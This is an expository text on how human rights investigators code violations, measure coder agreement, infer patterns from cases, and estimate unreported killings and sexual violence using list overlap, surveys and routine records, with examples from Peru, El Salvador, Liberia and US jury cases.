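Coders can compare cases only if they use the same words for the same acts. A controlled vocabulary is a fixed list of defined categories that every coder applies to every file. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group does statistical work for truth commissions and tribunals. Its *Controlled vocabulary* requires every violation that could occur to fit exactly one category. It also requires each definition to include a feature that separates it from all the others, examples of how to apply it, and a rule for counting violations, victims and perpetrators.

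Coding rules determine which acts count as a violation and how many violations are recorded. *On ensuring a higher level of data quality* (Silva, 2013) describes a vocabulary of 35 categories that a coalition documenting abuses in Sri Lanka was using. Its category "rape" covered forced vaginal or anal penetration by another person's genitals, but only if the perpetrator belonged to a listed party to the conflict. If several soldiers raped a woman in one continuous attack, coders counted one violation with several perpetrators, but they counted each act separately if different men raped her on separate occasions.

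The coalition's choices were reasonable for monitoring a conflict, but they affect the totals. Coders classified assault with an object as "genital abuse", whereas the International Criminal Court's definition of rape includes penetration with an object. They left out a rape by a neighbour who belonged to no listed group. A difference between the Sri Lankan count and another country's could therefore come entirely from the definitions. Databases of AI incidents have the same problem.

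Investigators sometimes settle on a category only after coding has begun. Haiti's truth commission realised only after coding all its cases that extortion had been one of the main abuses, so its staff had to go back through every file. Guatemala's commission had been coding for months before it had a clear definition of massacre, and South Africa's had a similar problem with severe ill-treatment. Recoding can fix this only if the original narratives survive and mention the act.

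Organisations disagree about whether to count rape separately or as a form of torture. HRDAG's *Typical Problems in the Development of Human Rights Information Management Systems* says there is no right answer, but that the choice will profoundly affect the conclusions. Analysts can count rape either way if coders record it as a subcategory of torture and fill in the subcategory every time.

### Ten files

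In an invented example, soldiers detained ten people, raped four of them, and then killed all ten. Two army units, A and B, each held five of the ten, and both units used the same two posts, East and West.

| | Files | Killings | Rapes if staff code only the gravest act | Rapes if staff code every act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East post | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| West post | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
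| Unit B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All files | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Some investigations code only the gravest act against each victim. HRDAG's *One victim = One violation = One perpetrator* gives the example of a man whom police detained, tortured and killed, and who appears in the data only as a killing. The UN mission in Guatemala used a rule of this kind in its reports before 1996. Applying the rule to the ten files gives ten killings and no rapes, although each entry is correct. Coding every act gives ten detentions, ten killings and four rapes. Two of the rapes took place at each post, but unit A was holding all four victims.

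That difference justifies a closer look at unit A, but it could be a coincidence. If the unit made no difference, all four rape victims would appear in the same unit's files about one time in 21. An analyst who also compared months, ages and commanders would have more chances to find such a coincidence.

The zero for unit B also needs checking. The victims are dead, so coders have to rely on witnesses and on what a doctor or forensic team could establish. If unit B buried its victims and left no witnesses, nobody knows whether its soldiers raped them. Coders need a separate entry for "unknown", or a unit that hides evidence will seem to have behaved better than one that doesn't.

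Totals also depend on the counting rule. If soldiers raped one of the four on three separate nights, unit A has four rape victims but six rapes. South Africa's truth commission decided to record only one violation of each kind per victim, which would give four rapes. Ball and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't affect the count of killings, since a person can be killed only once, but it undercounts torture and other abuses that recur. The South African coders recovered some of the repeated violations from the written narratives, but the published figures probably still overstate killing's share of the violence.

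### Whether coders agree

Two people can read the same statement and code it differently. HRDAG's *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)* describes how supervisors measure how often this happens by giving several coders the same document and comparing the results. At Guatemala's police archive, the coders met in one room and each coded the same 10 to 15 documents. They laid a transparent grid over each page and noted the coordinates of the words they had relied on. The coordinates made it possible to tell whether two coders disagreed about a category or had noticed different passages. Carolina López, who worked on the project, reports in the same source that these exercises led the team to refine its definitions.

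The simplest measure of agreement is the share of passages that two coders code the same way, but it can hide serious disagreement about a rare act. Suppose two coders read 100 passages. Both find a rape in the same four passages, each finds a rape in three others where the other coder finds none, and neither finds one in the remaining 90. Their overall agreement is 94 per cent. Their *specific agreement* on rape is twice the number of passages where both found it, divided by the sum of the number each coder found. That is 2 × 4 / (7 + 7), or 57 per cent.

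Another common measure, *kappa*, corrects for agreement by chance. Its formula is κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P₀ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder found rape in 7 per cent of passages, so Pₑ is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87. Kappa is therefore about 0.54.

Silva recommends reporting specific agreement alongside the overall figure, because neither overall agreement nor kappa shows which category coders disagree on. He considers the usual thresholds for acceptable agreement arbitrary, including the widely used 0.8. He also doubts that coders who all follow the same vocabulary make their decisions independently, as kappa assumes.

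Coders can also agree and be wrong, and the exercises won't reveal this because they detect only disagreement. López writes that mistakes are not so terrible if coders make them consistently, since the team can then identify and correct them. Consistent mistakes are certainly easier to correct, but somebody has to notice them first. South Africa's coders could have agreed perfectly and still left men out of the sexual abuse figures because their coding frame classified the men's torture as electric shock.

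### Testimonies and commanders in El Salvador

During El Salvador's civil war, the CDHES, a non-governmental human rights commission, took more than 9,000 testimonies. When the war ended in 1992, the CDHES wanted to identify the officers who had commanded the units responsible for the abuses. The peace settlement had created a truth commission and the Ad Hoc Commission, which reviewed military officers' records, and both could use this information. Ball (2000) describes the project in *The Salvadoran Human Rights Commission*.

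CDHES staff coded each testimony by victim, violation, date and unit. In a separate database, the project recorded which officer held which post and when. By matching the unit and date of a violation with these career records, the project could identify the officer in charge at the time.

The first design was too elaborate for the time available, and staff entered only about 125 cases in full. They switched to typing cases into word-processor tables and began to look up the commanders by hand. At 15 cases an hour, looking up commanders for all 7,000 cases would have taken about 470 hours. Ball instead wrote a program that turned the tables into a database, and standardised the spelling of each unit's name. He reports that the database covered 7,150 cases and 29,000 violations, although the summary table in his appendix has only 6,359 cases.

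The faster version recorded whether a victim had suffered each of 15 kinds of violation in an incident, but not what form the torture took. One of the cases that staff had entered in full concerned three men whom soldiers and a civil defence force detained in February 1989. Its list of tortures includes stripping one of the men and hanging him by the testicles. The faster version would have recorded this only as "torture". The summary table has 3,825 entries for torture and 175 for sexual violation. Those totals don't show how much of the torture was sexual, and they leave out anything witnesses chose not to mention.

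According to *Patrick Ball*, a speaker biography from the American Civil Liberties Union, the CDHES gave the two official bodies dossiers on more than 400 senior officers, and this information was critical to identifying the worst violators. The Ad Hoc Commission later recommended dismissing or transferring about a hundred officers, but it also had other sources, and a speaker biography is weak evidence of how much the database contributed.

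A sample entry in Ball's appendix shows why such a list needs careful reading. It links one officer to 39 cases with 321 victims in 1981, when he was personnel chief of the National Police. That title does not establish that he commanded the police who committed the abuses or knew about them. The totals also count two other cases twice, because they appear under both of his overlapping navy posts. Readers can spot this error only because the entry gives the case numbers.

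The list also lacks a baseline. The CDHES recorded more executions in 1981 than in any other year, so any senior police officer from that year would probably have a long entry. To find out whether a commander made a difference, an analyst would need to compare his unit before, during and after his command, or with similar units under other officers.

### From similar cases to a shared cause

Investigators who find similar cases still have to show what connects them. A shared method is good evidence of a connection if it is unusual or requires planning. Soldiers in many armies beat prisoners without any common instruction, but separate groups of interrogators are unlikely to invent the same five techniques independently, as the judges in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* recognised. Similarities among the victims suggest that the attackers selected them, especially if they spared others who were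 just as easy to reach.

Place and timing can help separate a unit's conduct from the general conditions of war. If rapes begin when a unit arrives in a district and stop when it leaves, the unit is the likely cause. If they rise and fall with the fighting whichever unit is present, investigators should look for a broader explanation, such as the collapse of local policing. Evidence about command can narrow the cause further, because abuses that recur under the same officer at different posts are harder to blame on a few undisciplined soldiers.

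Failure to punish can explain why attacks continue, though not the first attack. Soldiers who see that nobody investigates a rape have less reason to fear punishment for committing another. To make this argument, investigators need evidence that superiors knew about the attacks and did nothing. An empty disciplinary file could mean that officers ignored complaints or that no victim felt safe enough to make one.

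### When a practice helps to prove one case

In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights used a pattern of disappearances to help prove a single one. Armed men in civilian clothes had seized Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in the Honduran capital in September 1981, and his family never saw him again. The authorities denied holding him. People who make someone disappear usually try to destroy the evidence, so a court that insisted on direct proof would reward states for hiding it well.

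The Court accepted indirect evidence on two conditions. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case, had to prove that the Honduran government carried out or at least tolerated a practice of disappearances, and had to link Velásquez's disappearance to that practice. The Court found that between 100 and 150 people had disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984. The kidnappers often struck in daylight and in public, and they used vehicles with tinted windows and false number plates or none. Their victims were usually people whom officials considered dangerous to the state. Velásquez's case matched the others in method, timing and the victim's political activity, and the authorities had failed to investigate it properly, so the Court held Honduras responsible.

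One objection is that this is guilt by association. People also go missing for reasons unrelated to the state, and a government with a bad record could be held liable for all of those disappearances too. The risk is greatest when there are few cases, because the disputed disappearance may be a large part of the evidence for the practice. Here there were more than a hundred other cases, so leaving out the disputed one would have made little difference.

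A claim can fail if this link is not proved. In *Fairén Garbi and Solís Corrales* (1989), the same court considered two Costa Ricans who had disappeared while travelling through Honduras in December 1981. It again accepted that there had been a practice of disappearances. But the evidence conflicted on whether the two had left the country, and the court did not find enough to connect them to the practice. It held that Honduras's responsibility had not been proved.

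The Court also stressed in *Velásquez Rodríguez* that it was deciding a state's responsibility, not an individual's guilt. That distinction answers much of the objection. Evidence that an officer's unit often abducted people may be relevant at his criminal trial, but it doesn't prove that he ordered a particular abduction. A state has wider duties, including a duty to investigate, and the Court said Honduras would have breached this duty even without proof that its own agents had taken Velásquez.

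### Investigations that start from the pattern

In a national inquiry, investigators begin with a suspected pattern and then look for cases. The Asia Pacific Forum and Raoul Wallenberg Institute recommend choosing the subject by how many people the problem affects, how widely it has spread, how long it has lasted, whether it is changing and how severe its consequences are. Human rights institutions can often compel witnesses to attend and organisations to produce documents, so they can examine the policies behind individual cases. But people who have had bad experiences have the most reason to respond to a public invitation, so investigators need other evidence to establish how common those experiences are.

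South Africa announced a national inquiry of this kind in July 2026. Three public bodies, including the South African Human Rights Commission (SAHRC), will jointly examine how the criminal justice system handles gender-based violence and femicide. They want to identify systemic weaknesses in reporting, investigation and support for victims, according to the government news agency SAnews (*Chapter 9 institutions launch inquiry into criminal justice response to GBVF*, 2026). The first phase covers survivors' experiences and what happens before trial, including police investigations, forensic evidence, bail decisions and why cases are withdrawn.

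SAHRC's announcement, *Three Chapter 9 Institutions to conduct a joint National Inquiry* (2026), dated 21 July, set a deadline of 3 August for submissions. Two weeks is enough for an organisation that already has a report on file, but very little for a survivor who needs advice before deciding whether to take part. The commissions allow people to request confidentiality. They ask for records and statistics, and specifically invite evidence about children, migrants, people with disabilities and families whose relatives have died. A random sample of police case files, all coded in the same way, would be especially useful because it would include cases whose victims never hear about the inquiry, although it would still miss women who never went to the police.

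Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, is designed to investigate patterns of crime. It groups crimes into large thematic cases, some covering a type of crime and others a region or a group of victims. The judges compare reports from state agencies, victims' organisations and other sources, describe the patterns they find, and concentrate on the people most responsible.

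This approach was particularly useful for cases in which soldiers killed civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat. Recruiters had lured some of the victims away with offers of work. A single file could look like a record of a lawful military operation. Comparing the files exposed the staging and the shared incentive behind it. Commanders demanded high body counts, and the army rewarded soldiers for them. The court has put the number of victims between 2002 and 2008 at 6,402 or more. In September 2025 it sentenced twelve former soldiers for their part in these killings on the Caribbean coast.

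The court at first dealt with sexual violence within its other cases. Women's and LGBT organisations objected that this made sexual violence secondary to crimes such as kidnapping and hid what attacks in different regions had in common. In September 2023 the judges opened Case 11, on gender-based violence, which covers sexual and reproductive violence and attacks on people because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. They provisionally counted about 35,000 victims between 1957 and 2016. The case has separate parts for violence against civilians by the FARC, violence against civilians by state forces, and violence within the ranks of either side.

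At the end of 2024 the judges were still investigating Case 11 and had charged nobody in it. In a separate case that November, they charged six former FARC leaders over the recruitment of children, and described sexual and reproductive violence against the recruits as part of the pattern. One rape can therefore belong to two thematic cases, and it will be counted twice in the total unless the court's records link both cases to the same act. Case 11 also has a large gap, because right-wing paramilitaries committed much of the sexual violence that Colombian researchers have documented, and most of them are outside the court's jurisdiction.

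## Surveys and overlapping lists that estimate unreported harm

Coding makes recorded cases comparable, but it can't add cases that nobody recorded. A count of reports may therefore reflect whom the investigators reached more than the violence itself. HRDAG's analysts found an extreme example in Peru, where the state fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, between 1980 and 2000. COMISEDH, a Peruvian human rights organisation, listed 3,172 people killed or disappeared and attributed 92.5 per cent of these cases to the state. The truth commission listed 17,596 victims and attributed only 34.4 per cent of the cases to the state. These figures come from Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*.

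Both lists could be accurate. COMISEDH mainly recorded forced disappearances, typically by state forces. Ball, Asher and colleagues (2003) add in *How many Peruvians have died?* that human rights groups heard mostly from the families of the state's victims, and concentrated on the state because it had signed human rights treaties. In 2003, 95 per cent of the known killings by the Shining Path appeared only on the commission's list. An investigator with only the older lists would have concluded that the guerrillas killed very few people.

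Investigators can estimate unreported harm by comparing several lists of victims or by surveying a random sample of the population. Comparing lists works best for deaths, while surveys are usually better for sexual violence.

### Victims on neither list

In *multiple systems estimation*, statisticians use the overlap between separate lists of victims to estimate how many victims are on none of them. The method began in the 1890s as a way to estimate animal populations, and statisticians later used it to correct censuses.

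Suppose one organisation has a list of 400 victims and another has a list of 300, with 60 people on both. The first organisation has found 60 of the second's 300, or one in five. If it found one in five of all victims, the total is 400 × 5, or 2,000. The two lists contain 640 different people, so an estimated 1,360 victims are on neither. The general formula is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of people on both.

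In HuffPost's *In Syria, Uncovering the Truth Behind a Number*, Patrick Ball explains the logic by describing rubber balls thrown into two dark rooms. If the balls in one room keep colliding, that room is probably the smaller one. Lists that keep naming the same people likewise suggest a small number of victims.

The calculation is reliable only if both lists cover the same population and contain no duplicates, and the analysts match the names correctly. If they overlook ten of the 60 shared names because the spellings differ, the estimate rises to 2,400. In Peru, where the same person might appear as Llanque on one list and Yanque on another, the commission had two teams match the records separately. The teams agreed on 94 per cent of their decisions.

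The lists also have to be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If the two organisations refer families to each other, their lists might share 120 names instead of 60. The estimate then falls to 1,000, although there are still 2,000 victims. If the organisations avoid each other's areas and their lists share only 30 names, the estimate rises to 4,000.

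Finally, every victim has to have the same chance of appearing on a given list. This is rarely true in a war. Suppose that half of the 2,000 victims lived in a town and half in the hills, and that both organisations worked mostly in the town:

| | First list | Second list | On both lists | Estimated victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 360 | 250 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Hills | 40 | 50 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Town and hills together | 400 | 300 | 92 | 1,304 |

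The combined estimate misses about 700 people, probably those whom both organisations found hardest to reach. Estimating the town and the hills separately, which statisticians call *stratification*, gives the right answer. But the estimate for the hills depends on only two people who appear on both lists. With one shared name it would be 2,000, and with three it would be 667. If analysts divide their data too finely, each group has too few shared names for a reliable estimate.

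Analysts can use a third list to check whether the first two are independent. Suppose a church has a list of 200 victims, drawn evenly from the whole population, and that 40 of them are on the first organisation's list and 30 on the second's. If those organisations worked independently, about six of the 200 should be on both lists (40 × 30 / 200). If there are 12, the two organisations share names twice as often as they would by chance. An analyst who had estimated 1,000 victims from the 120 names shared by the two organisations' lists could then double the estimate to 2,000, the true number. This correction assumes that the two organisations overlap just as often among people the church never reached, which analysts can't test from the lists. With more lists, they can model more kinds of dependence, but they must always assume something about the people on no list.

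Statisticians can also divide the estimates by census figures to get rates. Ball and colleagues describe how analysts did this in Guatemala, estimating that indigenous people had been killed at five to eight times the rate of other people. The country's truth commission relied partly on this comparison when it found that the army had committed acts of genocide.

### How many people died in Peru

Peru's truth commission and its advisers matched six lists containing 24,692 different people. They combined the six into three and divided the country into 59 regions. Ball and colleagues estimated that 69,280 people had died, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 61,007 to 77,552, compared with earlier figures of about 23,000 to 35,000. They attributed 46 per cent of the deaths to the Shining Path, 30 per cent to the state and 24 per cent to others, including unidentified perpetrators.

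The national finding did not hold everywhere. In Ayacucho, the worst affected department, the data could not show whether the Shining Path or the state had killed more people. In Lima and neighbouring Callao, the state had killed more.

So few of the Shining Path's victims were on more than one list that the analysts could not estimate their number directly in most regions. Instead, they estimated the combined number of victims of the state and the Shining Path, then subtracted their estimate of the state's victims. An error in either estimate therefore carried over into the Shining Path's total.

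The economist Silvio Rendón challenged this method in *Capturing correctly* (2019). He estimated the Shining Path's victims directly in the nine regions where the lists overlapped enough, and extrapolated to the rest of the country. He also treated unidentified perpetrators as missing information, which the commission's analysts had not done. He estimated about 48,000 deaths in total, with the state responsible for significantly more of them than the Shining Path.

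Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, two of the original analysts, replied in the same journal. They objected that Rendón had chosen unrepresentative regions. A region has plenty of overlap when the lists have already found most of its victims, so regions with enough overlap to analyse will tend to be those with fewer missing people. They also had new data from a survey in which Peru's government had listed victims of the conflict. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) sets out the combined figures for the Shining Path, after the analysts had estimated who was responsible where the records did not say:

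| Where the victim appears | Victims of the Shining Path |
|---|---|
| The 2003 lists and the government survey | 4,340 |
| The 2003 lists only | 6,294 |
| The government survey only | 9,002 |
| Total recorded | 19,636 |

Rendón estimated a total of 18,341 victims of the Shining Path, fewer than the number already recorded. Applying the two-list formula to these figures gives 32,691. HRDAG doesn't recommend that estimate, because the survey and the earlier lists were not independent and some victims were easier to find than others. But it regards the result as a sign that the true total was far above Rendón's.

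In a rejoinder in the journal *Research & Politics*, Rendón argued that an estimate should be judged by its whole interval. He pointed out that 17,687, the recorded total before the missing perpetrators were filled in, was inside his interval and much closer to his estimate than to the commission's 31,331. He also questioned the merged data, which contained 10 per cent fewer killings by the state in his nine regions than the 2003 figures. Finally, he showed that the commission's subtraction method had performed badly by its own standards, with its models predicting negative numbers of killings for some combinations of lists in 26 regions.

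Rendón's comparison with the recorded total is unconvincing, because that total is a minimum. The adjusted count of 19,636 is inside his interval of 15,637 to 21,045, but the top of the interval allows for only about 1,400 unrecorded victims. The government survey had just found about 9,000 victims missing from the earlier lists. Matching errors could have inflated the count, but they would have to be very large to explain this difference. Rendón's criticism of the subtraction method is much stronger, and the original analysts later stopped using it.

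In June 2019, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues published a new analysis of all seven lists, which named 34,962 different people. Their model sorted victims into hidden groups whose members had similar chances of appearing on each list. One of the three researchers drew the regional boundaries without seeing the calculations, to avoid choosing regions that gave convenient results. They ran the model with two starting assumptions, or *priors*, about how likely a victim was to appear on a list. The "conservative" prior slightly favoured higher chances, which imply fewer victims missing from the lists. The "diffuse" prior was close to neutral in most regions.

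| Estimate | All deaths | By the Shining Path | By the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | 69,280 | 31,331 | 20,458 |
| *Capturing correctly* | about 48,000 | 18,341 | more than the Shining Path |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, conservative | 58,234 | 33,736 | 22,331 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, diffuse | 65,958 | 34,267 | 29,391 |

The researchers recommend the conservative estimate. Its 95 per cent interval is 56,741 to 61,289, and the interval for the diffuse estimate is 61,462 to 75,387. The two intervals don't overlap, although they come from the same data and model. Each interval allows for uncertainty within the model but not for the choice of prior, so a reader who sees only one will think the total is better known than it is.

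The finding that the Shining Path killed more people than the state is more secure, with a probability of practically 100 per cent under the conservative prior and 89.7 per cent under the diffuse one. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the number of people the state killed, which is estimated to be about 7,000 higher under the diffuse prior. The estimate for other perpetrators fell from 15,967 in 2003 to about 2,100, largely because the new model assigned unidentified cases to the groups most likely to be responsible. Rendón was right that these cases didn't belong in a separate category.

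### Why the method rarely works for sexual violence

Analysts need names to match lists. In Peru they discarded records without a full name, and in Syria HRDAG did the same for its initial count of deaths. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, reports that HRDAG could not confidently check incomplete records against eight organisations' lists. Rape survivors often speak only if nobody records their names, and an organisation that promised them confidentiality shouldn't hand its files to a matching team.

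Rapes also appear on too few lists for analysts to estimate how many went unreported. HRDAG used four sources to estimate that 17,723 people died in Syrian detention between 2011 and 2015, of whom 12,270 were documented by name. The sources overlapped because families searching for missing relatives report them to several organisations. A survivor of rape in the same prisons has little reason to report the rape to several organisations. Peru's commission registered 538 rapes, but analysts can't estimate the missing cases from one list.

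Even with several lists, the estimate would probably be too low. Shame and fear of reprisal keep some women off every list, so people on one list are more likely to be on another. This lowers the estimate, as in the example where it fell from 2,000 to 1,000. If half of all survivors never tell anyone, investigators can't estimate their number from the overlap among the other half.

Researchers have used the method to estimate how many people, including victims of sexual exploitation, are held in modern slavery in Britain and the Netherlands, where police and charities keep separate records of identified victims. The method might also work for wartime rape where clinics, courts and support groups keep similar records and can match them without exposing anyone.

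### Asking a random sample

In a random-sample survey, researchers choose respondents by chance from the whole population, including people who would never approach an investigator. They can then calculate a rate of harm directly, without needing names. But respondents still decide what to disclose, and the design of the interview affects their decision.

The wording of survey questions can greatly affect how much harm people report. In 1997 the criminologists Bonnie Fisher, Francis Cullen and Michael Turner ran two parallel telephone surveys of American college women, with more than 4,000 respondents in each. In the first, which described specific sexual acts in plain language, about 1.7 per cent of women reported a completed rape since the start of the academic year. In the second, which used questions modelled on the national crime survey, 0.16 per cent did. Many women evidently don't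 think of what happened to them as a crime, or don't call it rape, but will say yes when an interviewer describes the act.

Privacy can also affect whether people report harm. The Demographic and Health Surveys, a series of national household surveys in lower-income countries, ask only one woman per household about violence, and interviewers are supposed to stop if somebody else comes within hearing. If a husband or mother-in-law could listen, a woman might deny an assault to protect herself. Interviewing several women in one home could also reveal the subject of the questions to others in the household.

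Some researchers design surveys so that even the interviewer can't know a respondent's answer. Richard Traunmüller, Sara Kijewski and Markus Freitag used one such method, a *list experiment*, in a survey of 1,800 people in Sri Lanka, published in 2019. In a list experiment, a random half of the sample gets a short list of experiences and says how many apply, but not which ones. The other half gets the same list with sexual assault added. If the averages were 1.50 and 1.63, the difference would mean that about 13 per cent had been assaulted.

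In Sri Lanka, a list experiment put the share of respondents who had been assaulted at about 13 per cent, roughly ten times the share who disclosed an assault when asked directly. List experiments are imprecise because their result is a small difference between two averages and some people count carelessly. They also can't identify which respondents were assaulted. But the tenfold gap suggests that the direct questions missed most victims.

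Survey teams usually send women to interview women about sexual violence, because many respondents would find it harder or less safe to tell a man. Who should interview men is less clear, because a male survivor may fear another man's contempt but also find it humiliating to tell a woman. A team with enough interviewers can let respondents choose. Many surveys avoid the problem by interviewing only women, which leaves the same gap as the South African commission's chapter on women.

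In 2021, researchers led by Girmatsion Fisseha surveyed 5,171 randomly selected women of reproductive age in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. War had begun there in November 2020 between Tigrayan forces and the Ethiopian government, which Eritrean troops supported. The researchers reported in 2023 that about 10 per cent of the women had experienced sexual violence during the war and 8 per cent had been raped. More than two thirds of those who had been raped described a gang rape. A count of hospital visits or testimonies could not have given these rates.

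The survey left out women who had died or fled the region, and the team could not work in some areas that were unsafe or under occupation. If soldiers committed more rapes in those areas, the true rate for Tigray would be higher than the survey's estimate. The survey covered only women of reproductive age, so its estimate excludes men, girls and older women.

Refusals are another source of error, which is why surveys should publish their response rate. Suppose that 95 per cent of the women approached take part and 8 per cent of those report rape. If none of the women who refused had been raped, the rate among all the women approached would be 7.6 per cent. If all of them had been, it would be 12.6 per cent. With a response rate of 60 per cent, the range would be 4.8 to 44.8 per cent. A high response rate narrows the range, but it doesn't correct for women who take part and don't disclose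 that they were raped.

### The Liberian figure

Misread surveys can also greatly exaggerate sexual violence. For years, journalists and human rights organisations repeated that three quarters of Liberian women and girls had been raped during the country's civil war. In October 2016 a UN report gave a range of 61.4 to 77.4 per cent. *Were 75 percent of Liberian women and girls raped?* (Cohen and Hoover Green, 2016) traces the upper figure to a World Health Organization survey of 412 women in two counties, published in 2004.

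That survey included only women and girls who had survived sexual or gender-based violence. Of the 412 survivors, 77.4 per cent, or about 319, had experienced rape rather than another form of violence. Because the survey included no women who had not experienced such violence, it could not be used to calculate how common rape was in Liberia. The UN report acknowledged in a footnote that the figure might be inflated because the sample included people in a displacement camp, but it did not mention that the survey had admitted only survivors.

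Cohen and Hoover Green also checked whether the claim was plausible. Liberia had about a million women and roughly 100,000 former combatants, so if three quarters of the women had been raped, there would have been at least seven rapes for every combatant, male or female. That ratio doesn't disprove the claim, because some fighters may have raped many women and civilians commit rape too, but it is high enough that somebody should have checked the original survey before repeating the figure.

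The best comparison available to Cohen and Hoover Green was Liberia's Demographic and Health Survey, in which about 18 per cent of women reported having experienced some form of sexual violence in their lives. That figure can't simply replace the old one, because it includes violence outside the war and acts other than rape, and it misses women who did not want to tell an interviewer. Other published figures for wartime assaults on Liberian women range from 12 to 92 per cent, depending on the wording of the questions, the county and whether the researchers included domestic violence. Cohen and Hoover Green say that nobody knows the right number.

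In an earlier article, *Dueling incentives* (2012), Cohen and Hoover Green explained why such figures spread. Advocacy organisations need dramatic claims to win attention and funding now, but they also need a reputation for accuracy in the long run. Policymakers want statistics, many crises compete for their attention, and a figure such as 75 per cent is easy to remember. They add that some readers believed the figure too readily because it fitted racist ideas about Africa.

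An exaggerated figure can harm later victims by raising the rate of violence that people consider serious. In neighbouring Sierra Leone, 9 per cent of women and girls reported rape. Cohen and Hoover Green feared that such a rate, which can represent an epidemic of sexual violence, would seem small to people who expected three in four.

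## Routine records compared with an expected rate

Surveys are expensive, and researchers usually run them only after somebody suspects a problem. But courts, hospitals and police forces already keep lists of jurors, deaths and traffic citations for their own purposes. These records can reveal a pattern that no single entry shows, if investigators know roughly what the numbers should have been. Most disputes about this kind of evidence are about that expected number.

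### Grand juries in Hidalgo County

In 1972 a grand jury in Hidalgo County, on the Texas border with Mexico, indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary with intent to rape. A grand jury decides whether someone should stand trial. To list potential grand jurors, a judge in the county appointed a few commissioners, who picked 15 to 20 people they considered suitable instead of drawing names by lot. After his conviction Partida, who was Mexican-American, argued that this system discriminated against Mexican-Americans. The list in his own case was weak evidence of that, since ten of the 20 people on it had Spanish surnames.

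In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the US Supreme Court compared eleven years of grand jury lists with the population of a Texas county. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the population, but only 339 of the 870 people summoned between 1962 and 1972, or 39 per cent. If the commissioners had drawn names at random from the population, the expected number of Mexican-Americans would have been 870 × 0.791, or about 688. The *standard deviation* measures how much random draws vary. For n people and a group that makes up a share p of the population, it is √(n × p × (1 − p)), which here is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The shortfall of 349 people was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted in a footnote that social scientists become suspicious at two or three, and it calculated the probability of so large a gap arising by chance as less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

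Texas objected that many Mexican-Americans in the county had little schooling, and grand jurors had to be literate. The Court tried a narrower comparison. Among people aged 25 or over with at least some schooling, 65 per cent were Mexican-American. The table applies its formula to both shares:

| Lists compared | Assumed Mexican-American share | People summoned | Expected | Observed | Gap in standard deviations |
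|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lists, 1962–72 | 79.1% | 870 | 688 | 339 | 29 |
| All lists, 1962–72 | 65% | 870 | 566 | 339 | 16 |
| Lists under the judge in Partida's case | 79.1% | 220 | 174 | 100 | 12 |
| Lists under the judge in Partida's case | 65% | 220 | 143 | 100 | 6 |
| Partida's own list | 79.1% | 20 | 16 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Partida's own list | 65% | 20 | 13 | 10 | 1.4 |

With the lower share, Partida's own list is consistent with chance. The longer series of 870 people is far outside the range of chance with either share, so the dispute about schooling hardly affected that result, though it would have been decisive if his list had been the only evidence.

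The calculation rules out random selection from the population, but it doesn't show how the commissioners chose instead. Justice Lewis Powell, one of four dissenters, wrote that a person could accept that the gap was not due to chance "without agreeing that it resulted from purposeful invidious discrimination". Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican-American, and so was the judge who appointed them. A lower court had suggested that the commissioners, who came from the wealthier classes, picked people like themselves. That would have kept most Mexican-Americans off the lists because they were poor. The harm would then be systemic but not intended.

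To deal with this uncertainty, the majority of the judges required Texas to explain the gap once Partida had shown that it was large and that the selection system was open to abuse. Texas lost because it never called the commissioners to testify. This rule is sensible for a trial, because the state could easily have asked its own commissioners how they worked, but an investigator who wants to know what caused the gap still has to ask them.

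The eleven-year total also does not show that the Mexican-American share of the lists fell to 30 per cent in 1964 and had risen to 52.5 per cent by 1972. Chief Justice Warren Burger, another dissenter, pointed out that one list from late 1971 was 70 per cent Mexican-American. He thought it indefensible to judge a 1972 grand jury by what the county had done ten years earlier. But the most recent lists were still at least six standard deviations below the expected number, so the practice had not ended, though it was probably weakening.

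Smaller samples give much less certain answers. In *Hanson Joseph Boykins v. Ross Maggio, Jr., Warden, Louisiana State Penitentiary*, judges applied the same formula to a Louisiana court that had summoned 79 Black people when 93 were expected. The gap was 1.56 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a shortfall of that size about one time in 17. Of the people summoned, 17 Black jurors served, against an expected 27. That shortfall was more than a third of the expected number, but it was only two standard deviations because the sample was so small.

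### Police records and a disputed benchmark

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue a police force for a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. The phrase means much the same as it did in the trucking case. The department's investigators read use-of-force reports, watch body-camera footage, interview officers and residents, and analyse records of stops and arrests. They publish their findings and then usually negotiate a consent decree, a reform agreement that a judge enforces.

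An unusually low number can be a sign of a problem. In a 2011 report on New Orleans, the Justice Department found that police had misclassified large numbers of possible sexual assaults, often under a code for miscellaneous incidents, and had then failed to investigate them properly. An auditor who opened one of those files would have seen a minor matter that an officer had closed, but the city's annual totals were much harder to explain. New Orleans police were recording fewer rapes than murders, while in most American cities recorded rapes far outnumber murders. A city with so many murders was unlikely to have had so few rapes, so the low total probably reflected how police recorded them.

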